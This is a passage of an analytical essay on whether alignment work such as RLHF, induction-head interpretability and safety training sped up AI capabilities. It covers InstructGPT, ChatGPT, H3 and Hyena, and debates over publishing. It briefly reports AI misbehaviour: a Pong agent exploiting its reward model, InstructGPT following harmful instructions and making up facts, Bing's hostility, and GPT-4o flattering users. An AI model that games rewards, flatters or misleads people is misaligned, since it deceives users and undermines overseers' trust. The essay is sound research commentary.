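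The low cost was the main advance. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and said their contribution was scaling it up to modern systems.

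They also expected the method to be useful. They wrote in their introduction that removing the need for an exact reward would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning, and they discussed misalignment a few sentences later. Anyone who uses a machine benefits from being able to tell it what they want, so some capability spillover was likely from the start.

### How RLHF trains a language model

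A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, which isn't the same as answering requests. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to correct this. They worked in four steps:

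1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
3. A reward model learned to give each answer a score that would predict these choices.
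4. The model from the first step answered prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

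The last step also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first step produced. For an answer y to a prompt x, the model in training receives

r(x, y) − c · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the probability that it gives this answer, π₀ is the probability that the original gave it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely to give the answer, the penalty is about 2.3c.

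The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates what people like. It is most reliable for answers like those people ranked, and a model that moves far from them may find strange answers that the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2017. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

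### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained models called InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

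Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The imitation step took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of tasks their customers had, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

Much of the gain came from making existing ability easier to use. GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but only with careful prompting. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, compared with 85% without the prompt. On the reward model's scale, the gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.9, so a good prompt closed roughly half of it. In the growth equation, this is mainly a rise in u, the usable share of output. This rise would have done little directly for AI research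 in 2022, because models could do so little of that research then. If RLHF brought an intelligence explosion closer, it probably did so by making AI commercially successful.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on the commonsense test but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

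Vinge had expected competition to favour unrestricted machines over safe ones, but in this experiment the people comparing the models preferred the aligned one despite its lower test scores. The alignment was modest, though. The researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and the resulting model usually followed harmful instructions too. When told to write something toxic, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In tasks such as summarising a text, however, it made up information that wasn't in the input 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

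### Whether RLHF explains ChatGPT's success

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, it called the chatbot a sibling of InstructGPT. It used the same training methods for both but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data. OpenAI thanked Ouyang and several other InstructGPT researchers among the contributors.

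One of Christiano's critics overstated the case by taking this to mean that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which AIwire (2022) described as a series of models trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Christiano thought this stronger model mattered a great deal, and that earlier chatbots had disappointed people mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

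The public could have used such a model earlier. InstructGPT had been on sale since January 2022, but only through an interface for software developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the model for ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to build a chat product. OpenAI's rules had also long prohibited many kinds of chatbot. When the company offered a free web page where anyone could type a question, people noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. Christiano believed that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

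OpenAI's commercial models offer one test of that belief. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and on the model's own highest-rated answers. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was better by a real but modest amount. The two models may also have learned from different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

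All the models in the InstructGPT experiment started from GPT-3, so the experiment can isolate the effect of the training that followed. Contractors preferred the fully trained model's answers 73% of the time over those of a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, although the preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were. Even if he was right, that would reduce the credit due to reinforcement learning but not to alignment work, because OpenAI's alignment team had also built the imitation step, for the same reasons.

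Several critics thought RLHF made more difference to a model's worst answers than to its typical ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about answers bad enough to make the news. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the team behind ChatGPT had just watched Facebook take its Galactica bot offline after it generated false research. If RLHF made OpenAI confident enough to release a chatbot, comparing average answers would miss most of the effect of RLHF.

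Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, seemed to support this. It was hostile to some users, and Christiano's main critic argued that RLHF made the difference between a product that could succeed and one that could not. This argument relied on an outside researcher's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. Christiano blamed poor training data. The chatbot repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of them had RLHF. Since nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained its model, this is weak evidence for either side.

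When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT at refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful output. RLHF probably made an early public release easier. But similar models had attracted little attention in the ten months before ChatGPT, which is strong evidence that RLHF alone couldn't have produced ChatGPT's success.

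### How much money ChatGPT brought in

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Microsoft had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was building the technology into its Office programs and its search engine. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought a figure of 30 million users, still extraordinary for a product two months old, was much more reliable. It came from people who had seen OpenAI's numbers, while the larger estimate came from a company that infers traffic partly from browser extensions.

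Christiano's main critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, and later raised the estimate of that impact by 50% after reading the 100 million figure that Willison doubted.

At first Christiano thought $10 billion was unreasonable. OpenAI's value also depended on GPT-4, its programming model Codex and its image generator DALL-E, and people would have discovered how good language models had become by the time GPT-4 came out. But the critic was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including the internal budgets of the large technology companies, and guessed the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano was willing to accept.

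They still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring forward AI that matches people across the board by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic thought each dollar of new investment would be three to five times as effective because it would be aimed more directly at such AI than most AI spending was. There was also some chance that the race between the companies would matter far more than the money.

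The growth equation gives a rough check on these numbers. If extra money acts like extra research labour, and λ is 0.6, then spending 2% to 5% more for one year brings progress forward by 4 to 11 days. If each extra dollar has the effect of three to five ordinary ones, the gain is two to seven and a half weeks. Most of the disagreement comes from this multiplier, for which the critic offered no data. The critic's higher figures also require the extra spending to continue beyond a year or the race to have effects of its own, both of which are plausible.

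OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. For the critic's upper estimate of 16 weeks to be right, each week of earlier excitement would then have to produce slightly more than a week of earlier progress. But OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it had its predecessors, in which case the excitement could have come much later.

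Christiano's estimate for his own work was smaller still. He made what he called a wild guess that his involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Many people worked on RLHF, so its total effect could be much larger even if his figure is correct.

### Whether others would have done it soon

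All these estimates depend on how much later something like ChatGPT would have appeared if alignment researchers had not worked on RLHF. Christiano was sure that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. His example was John Schulman, who led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke's introduction to an interview with him. Christiano thought that Schulman had turned to language models because GPT-3 was so good, and that he would have tried RLHF or something equally effective without any influence from the alignment team.

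The critic did not consider Schulman an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone, the critic knew of no other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF in the more than two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

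Accounts from inside OpenAI also suggest that ChatGPT was far from inevitable. According to the techyes history, the team saw the release as risky because chatbots seemed to be a neglected area with no successful precedents. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4. Willison relays a report in *Forbes* that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and changed course in November, after its more specialised alternatives failed to catch on internally. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an executive told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4.

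But according to Willison's summary of the same story, OpenAI hurried mainly because it feared another company would upstage it. If that fear was justified, the race had already started, and a rival chatbot might have appeared within months. People inside OpenAI also hesitated more about the product than about the method. Waiting for GPT-4 would have delayed the excitement without changing anyone's plans to use RLHF.

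Mainstream researchers were also working on the same problem, by testing whether training a model on many tasks helps it with new ones. Their work produced FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on each collection and compared them with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, largely because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, while the collections consisted of tasks that a computer can mark. Anyone selling a model trained on these collections would have heard customers complain about its open-ended writing, and asking people which answers they prefer is a fairly obvious response.

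The field adapted quickly once ChatGPT showed that the approach was worthwhile. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting models to new languages, lists three newer methods that learn from human judgements without a separate reward model, including direct preference optimization, from 2023. But a good idea can also go unused for years. TeamDay's profile of John Schulman quotes him as believing that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019.

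A delay of months seems more likely than one of several years. By 2022 OpenAI had paying customers who wanted models to follow instructions, and the basic idea of learning from human preferences was about a decade old. But the critic is right that "someone would have done it" doesn't make the effect zero. Christiano agreed, and said that nearly everything in science and engineering matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner.

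### Whether later alignment work needed it

Christiano thought the earlier start was worth having. In many proposals for aligning systems more capable than people, a human judges the AI with help from other AI systems. In debate, for example, two systems argue and a person decides between them. These methods need the same techniques as RLHF for training on expensive human judgements. He also thought that researchers learn more from watching a simple method fail than from predicting how it would fail, and that few people would take exotic problems seriously while nobody had fixed the ordinary ones.

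One reader replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits for alignment would also have come anyway, and the early work achieved nothing. If they would not have, the reader argued, the early work is responsible for the speedup. Christiano answered that timing matters for both the benefits and the speedup, so one has to compare a somewhat earlier start on harder alignment problems with somewhat earlier progress in capability. That is the right comparison, but it means his second argument does not support his third, because the sooner others would have developed RLHF, the less the alignment team gained by going first.

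Christiano also conceded that most of the methods that were supposed to build on RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, which weakens the third argument. He had expected debate and similar techniques to produce interesting results with a much smaller model, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Alignment researchers could therefore have left RLHF to the companies that wanted to sell it, worked on something else, and taken up the harder methods once models were large enough. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. The early start still gave people practice in turning alignment ideas into working systems, but he didn't estimate how much that was worth.

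Christiano also defended RLHF for its effect on takeoff. He argued that if nobody had made language models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and investment would have risen more abruptly when they found out. He preferred a world in which the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which they cost $1 billion, because less room would remain for a sudden increase in spending. He also expected the most useful safety work to come when researchers had systems close to the dangerous level. On this view, RLHF shortened the wait for AI that matches human researchers but made the later period less abrupt. One reader objected that the delay would have been better still if people had then decided not to rush. That is true, but OpenAI's two-week deadline gives little reason to expect such restraint.

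### RLHF and reasoning models

Christiano wrote his defence before the arrival of "reasoning models", which may be the most important development for AI research. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning to train these models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Much of this training used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. If that technique grew out of RLHF, the alignment work of 2017 to 2022 had a much larger effect than a few weeks of extra investment would suggest.

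The central idea, training on checkable answers, has a different origin. A checkable answer provides an exact reward, and reinforcement learning had already succeeded with exact rewards when Christiano and colleagues began their work. They built the reward model for tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. OpenAI said ChatGPT made false statements partly because there was "currently no source of truth" during its reinforcement learning. Training on checkable answers doesn't need human comparisons, which are the part of RLHF that made it an alignment method.

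RLHF may still have contributed much of the engineering. Before 2017, researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning to train systems to play games and control simulated robots. Running it on a language model with 175 billion parameters took new software and much trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model of that size could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion parameters instead. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had a team that knew how to do this work, and models that followed instructions well enough to be given a problem to solve. But the learning algorithm, which Schulman had invented in 2017, came from general research, and someone with his background would have had good reason to try it on language models even without RLHF.

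Reinforcement learning on checkable answers would therefore almost certainly have come anyway, though perhaps later. How much later depends on how much of the software and experience behind the first reasoning models came from RLHF. Only people inside the companies can know that. Even a delay of a few months would be far more than the few days Christiano attributed to his own work, and more than he allowed for the release of ChatGPT.

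## Interpretability research and the design of new models

RLHF made existing models easier to use and to sell. Interpretability research could also speed up AI, because understanding how a model works can help people design the next one. The best-documented case began with a safety paper about how language models pick up patterns from their input. Within a year, other researchers had used the paper in designing replacements for a central component of those models.

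### What an induction head does

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to explain how a language model learns from the text in its prompt (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Their motive was safety. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix its present problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models.

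Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works together with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
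2. At the second "cat", the induction head finds the token that followed "cat" last time, which is "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

After "sat", the same steps produce "on", then "the", then "mat". The rule is to predict B after A B … A. It works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

The circuit could also explain how a model such as GPT-3 picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Olsson and colleagues measured this kind of learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Models gained most of the ability during a short phase early in training, as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small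 models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers warned that something else in the same phase might be responsible.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test on artificial sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance when all their induction heads were disabled, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads clearly matter for this kind of task, but larger models may also have other ways to do it.

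### How H3 used the finding

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i
y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. The matrices A, B, C and D determine what the model keeps, adds and reads out. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but were worse than transformers at language.

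In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to look for the missing ability. In the induction head task, a marker appears somewhere in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer 2. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that abilities like these account for most learning from context, but credited the associative recall test to other work.

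They concluded that state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a sequence. Their new layer, H3, supplies both abilities:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift part holds the last few tokens, so the layer can detect that "a" has just appeared. The first multiplication then passes the 2 to the diagonal part, which keeps it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q outputs the 2.

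Fu and colleagues compared H3 with attention and with two older state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces. The first two columns give accuracy on the tests, and the last two give perplexity on ordinary web text for models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
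|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 performed almost as well as the transformer. The version with two attention layers did better than the transformer, and larger versions, up to 2.7 billion parameters, generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. Some of the speed came from a better algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, for running the layer on graphics chips.

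Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues built on H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) and relied on interpretability more openly. They used recall and induction tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to work out which properties of attention a less compute-intensive layer had to copy. For example, the layer's operation has to depend on its input, and the layer has to connect tokens at any distance. They made the tasks harder by enlarging the vocabulary and lengthening the sequences, then checked whether layers that did well on them also did well on language.

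At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. It was twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000. These savings were large, but the models were hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones of the day.

### How far such designs have spread

Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard part of large models. Hybrid designs spread instead, keeping some attention layers and replacing the rest with layers that use less compute and have a fixed-size memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the models built this way.

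The largest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Kimi's announcement (2026), it was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a type of layer that needs less computation. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro, from November, keeps all 69. Moonshot claims that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. But *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes this to several changes at once, including better data, so the Kimi Delta Attention layers account for only part of the gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids too.

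Kimi Delta Attention is only distantly related to H3. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later co-developed Mamba, a 2023 state space model that its designers also tested on an induction task. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) improved on Mamba's successor by adding the delta rule, under which a layer looks up what it has stored for a token and stores only the correction. Kimi Delta Attention refines that layer by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. In test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, this refinement raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The delta rule did not come from research on induction heads, since researchers were already using it in efficient attention layers in 2021.

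In 2023 the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that designs like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that no capability advance inspired by interpretability had held up as models grew. This skepticism was reasonable then, but layers in the same broad family as H3 now make up most of a leading open model.

### How much sooner the designs came

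Interpretability research has influenced the design of new models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) reports that work on induction heads was a core motivation for two recent capability papers, as their authors confirmed. Poli and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that Hyena would not have been possible without research of this kind. But acknowledgements are customarily generous, and they don't show when someone else would have found a similar design.

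The last column of the table is more informative. Without attention layers, H3's perplexity was 12.5% lower than that of Gated State Spaces, a layer designed without the recall tests. With two attention layers in each model, the difference shrank to 1%, and the hybrid with the older layer also beat the transformer. Anyone who mixed the two kinds of layer could therefore have gotten most of the advantage of a hybrid without knowing about induction heads.

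Later work supports this. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the efficient layers that do best on their own are not always the best in a hybrid, and that recall improves when a model keeps more full attention. Efficient layers also have a basic limit on recall, because a memory of fixed size must eventually run out of room. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers copy text better than state space models, whose memory doesn't grow with the input. Fu and colleagues tried to build recall into the efficient layer, while today's hybrids mostly get it by keeping some attention.

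Interpretability probably did more to identify the problem than to solve it. It gave designers a quick test for an important weakness, and they still use recall tests to choose between layers. But people already knew that state space models lagged at language, and associative recall was an obvious thing to try.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Assume Hyena's 20% saving had held for the largest models, every laboratory had adopted it at once, and Olsson and colleagues had brought it forward by six months. Needing 20% less computation is equivalent to having a 25% larger computing budget. If that acts like 25% more research labour and λ is 0.6, research would have gone about 14% faster for six months, bringing later progress forward by about 26 days. The first two assumptions are far too generous, and the six months is only a guess. The real effect was probably a matter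 of days, though a finding that nobody else was close to making could have a much larger effect.

### The argument about publishing

H3 alarmed some alignment researchers, and their concern helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post in April 2023. The two saw three ways interpretability could advance capability. It might directly produce a better model, give someone an idea for one, as with H3, or help developers see sooner whether a training run had worked. They knew of no case in which it had directly produced a better model. But they thought the small number of spillovers might only mean that interpretability was still too primitive to be useful, and that better tools would help safety and capability about equally.

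They proposed matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would first show a few trusted people any basic insight into how networks learn, and would widely publish low-risk work, such as the discovery of one more circuit. They also warned against being reassured by a record of harmless papers, which is little evidence about the effects of a major one, because a few findings account for most of the impact.

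This rule might well have kept the paper on induction heads private, since it reported a basic insight. Papers of this sort also draw new people into interpretability, which Hobbhahn and Chan counted among the main benefits of publishing.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capability, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the research went well, researchers would find serious capability improvements before they understood AI well enough to make it safe, and that by then they would need to work in private. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capability. He also thought it much more important to stop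 people publishing direct capability research.

Some readers of Soares's post defended openness. One thought the benefits of sharing interpretability work would outweigh the dangers, since plenty of people already share capability work. Another thought Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a search for one big insight. This commenter argued that if interpretability consists largely of software tools, it improves as thousands of people use the tools, complain about problems and fix them. The commenter would accept capability arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone inspect their models fairly easily.

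People also disagreed about what the small number of spillovers showed. One commenter replied to Hobbhahn and Chan that the case against publishing needs a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capability, and that the record so far did not support one. A reader of Soares's post once had similar doubts, having seen only two papers that used interpretability to improve language models, both from the same laboratory. But this reader had begun to wonder whether researchers would look to interpretability for ideas as larger models made experimenting with designs more expensive.

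Far more people work on capability than on interpretability, and the two sides also drew opposite conclusions from this. Some concluded that publishing helps interpretability progress relative to capability, because even a small gain matters a lot to a small field, while others concluded that capability researchers would be the first to exploit whatever was published.

One commenter on the H3 case study pointed out that if there are many ways to improve capability, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable if nobody has one. H3 fits the point about capability, since the older layer did almost as well in a hybrid. The argument would weaken if tinkering became too expensive and other ideas ran short. So the case for openness was good in 2023, but it doesn't settle what to do with a finding that has no substitute.

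The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about how closely the two kinds of progress are linked. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making a network more interpretable also make it worse at its task, and he thought such work was especially worth publishing. Another researcher, named only as Lucius, thought alignment would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably also build much stronger systems. Both could be right, because Casper was describing existing methods while Lucius was describing a distant goal.

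### Interpretability in training and in finding faults

By 2025 interpretability still had a better record of improving models than of making them safer. Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that it had already led to better state space models, better vision models and better ways of steering language models from the inside. The first two are capability gains, while steering could improve capabilities or safety, depending on the behaviour people steer towards. Potts counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes his list of successes longer than it would be under a stricter definition.

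On safety, Potts was optimistic about the long run but could not yet point to a success. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users after an update. People noticed the fault from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. The fix was a modest safety gain, but it came from ordinary testing rather than interpretability research.

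In a case like this, a working interpretability tool might let developers see during training that the model was learning to flatter, and correct it before release. That would make the model safer and raise the usable share of its output. It would also save a round of development, which would shorten the time between models.

Some recent interpretability work is directly about efficiency. *Who Asks, Who Answers* examines how hybrid models, which combine attention layers with layers that need less compute, retrieve information. It finds that the lower-compute layers build the query that the attention layers use to find the right token. The stated purpose is to learn which lower-compute layers a designer can remove or redesign without damaging recall. The finding is about mechanism, and the benefit it promises is a cheaper model rather than a safer one. In 2022, designers of new architectures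 had borrowed from safety researchers, but here the interpretability work itself addresses a design problem.

Interpretability could also bring in money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that opaque models can't be used for some kinds of decision because the law requires an explanation, and that interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns a model finds in DNA and proteins. In *On optimism for interpretability*, the company Goodfire says it wants to replace unreliable models with deliberately designed ones. This is still an ambition, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. If interpretability did open such markets, it would speed up AI by attracting investment, much as RLHF did, even if it never improved another architecture.

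## Whether alignment training costs capability or adds it

Alignment training changes the model itself, whereas interpretability can help people design a better one. In some experiments, alignment training made the model worse at other tasks, an effect called an alignment tax, and in others it made the model better. The result depends heavily on what the training teaches and how researchers score the answers.

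### Early results: small models lost, large models gained

One of the first measurements used hardly any training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a 4,600-word prompt before each task, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the small models clearly worse, probably because it confused them, but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

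A long prompt takes up room in the model's input, so the researchers also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. This method, context distillation, minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt are from the original's predictions with it. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distillation cost models of every size a little accuracy, though changes to the format of the test mattered far more.

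This was a mild form of alignment. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce capability more.

The next year, many of the same researchers tried RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of human judgements. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. After training on both, small models did much worse on standard language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they saw only the question, and did about as well as before when it came with worked examples. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment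 training compromises the capability of large models.

The gain mostly disappeared when the models also saw examples. RLHF therefore probably added little skill and instead taught the models what kind of answer people wanted, which examples also do. The programming results fit this explanation. RLHF improved the large models' code even though the human judgements included almost no programming, but giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better. InstructGPT had improved for much the same reason, despite its losses on some public tests.

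Bai and colleagues noted that size may not explain the whole difference. They had collected the human judgements on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled what a large model would already write. The small models may have got worse partly because the training pushed them towards answers very unlike their own.

They also found that the two goals conflicted. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising harmless answers, and one trained only on judgements of harmlessness did much worse than chance at recognising helpful ones. Larger models handled the conflict better. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Developers have a commercial reason to train for helpfulness because customers pay for it, so any loss of capability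 from alignment is more likely to come from training a model to refuse.

### The cost of teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability reasoning models lose in safety training. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, a chat model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions to hard problems. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, and compared two sets of refusals. DirectRefusal has the same short piece of thinking before every refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning about each question.

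| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more willing to answer harmful questions. Safety training on DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. Huang and colleagues called this loss a safety tax and thought it looked unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

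The experiment is better evidence against this training recipe than against safety training in general. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and used only refusals, so it may have taught the model to stop thinking early whatever the question. DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the experiment, said the final stage of its own training improved helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. The loss from SafeChain is also less certain than it looks in the table. One of the three tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and the score on it fell from 40% to 30%. That is a difference of three problems, but it accounts for almost half the average loss.

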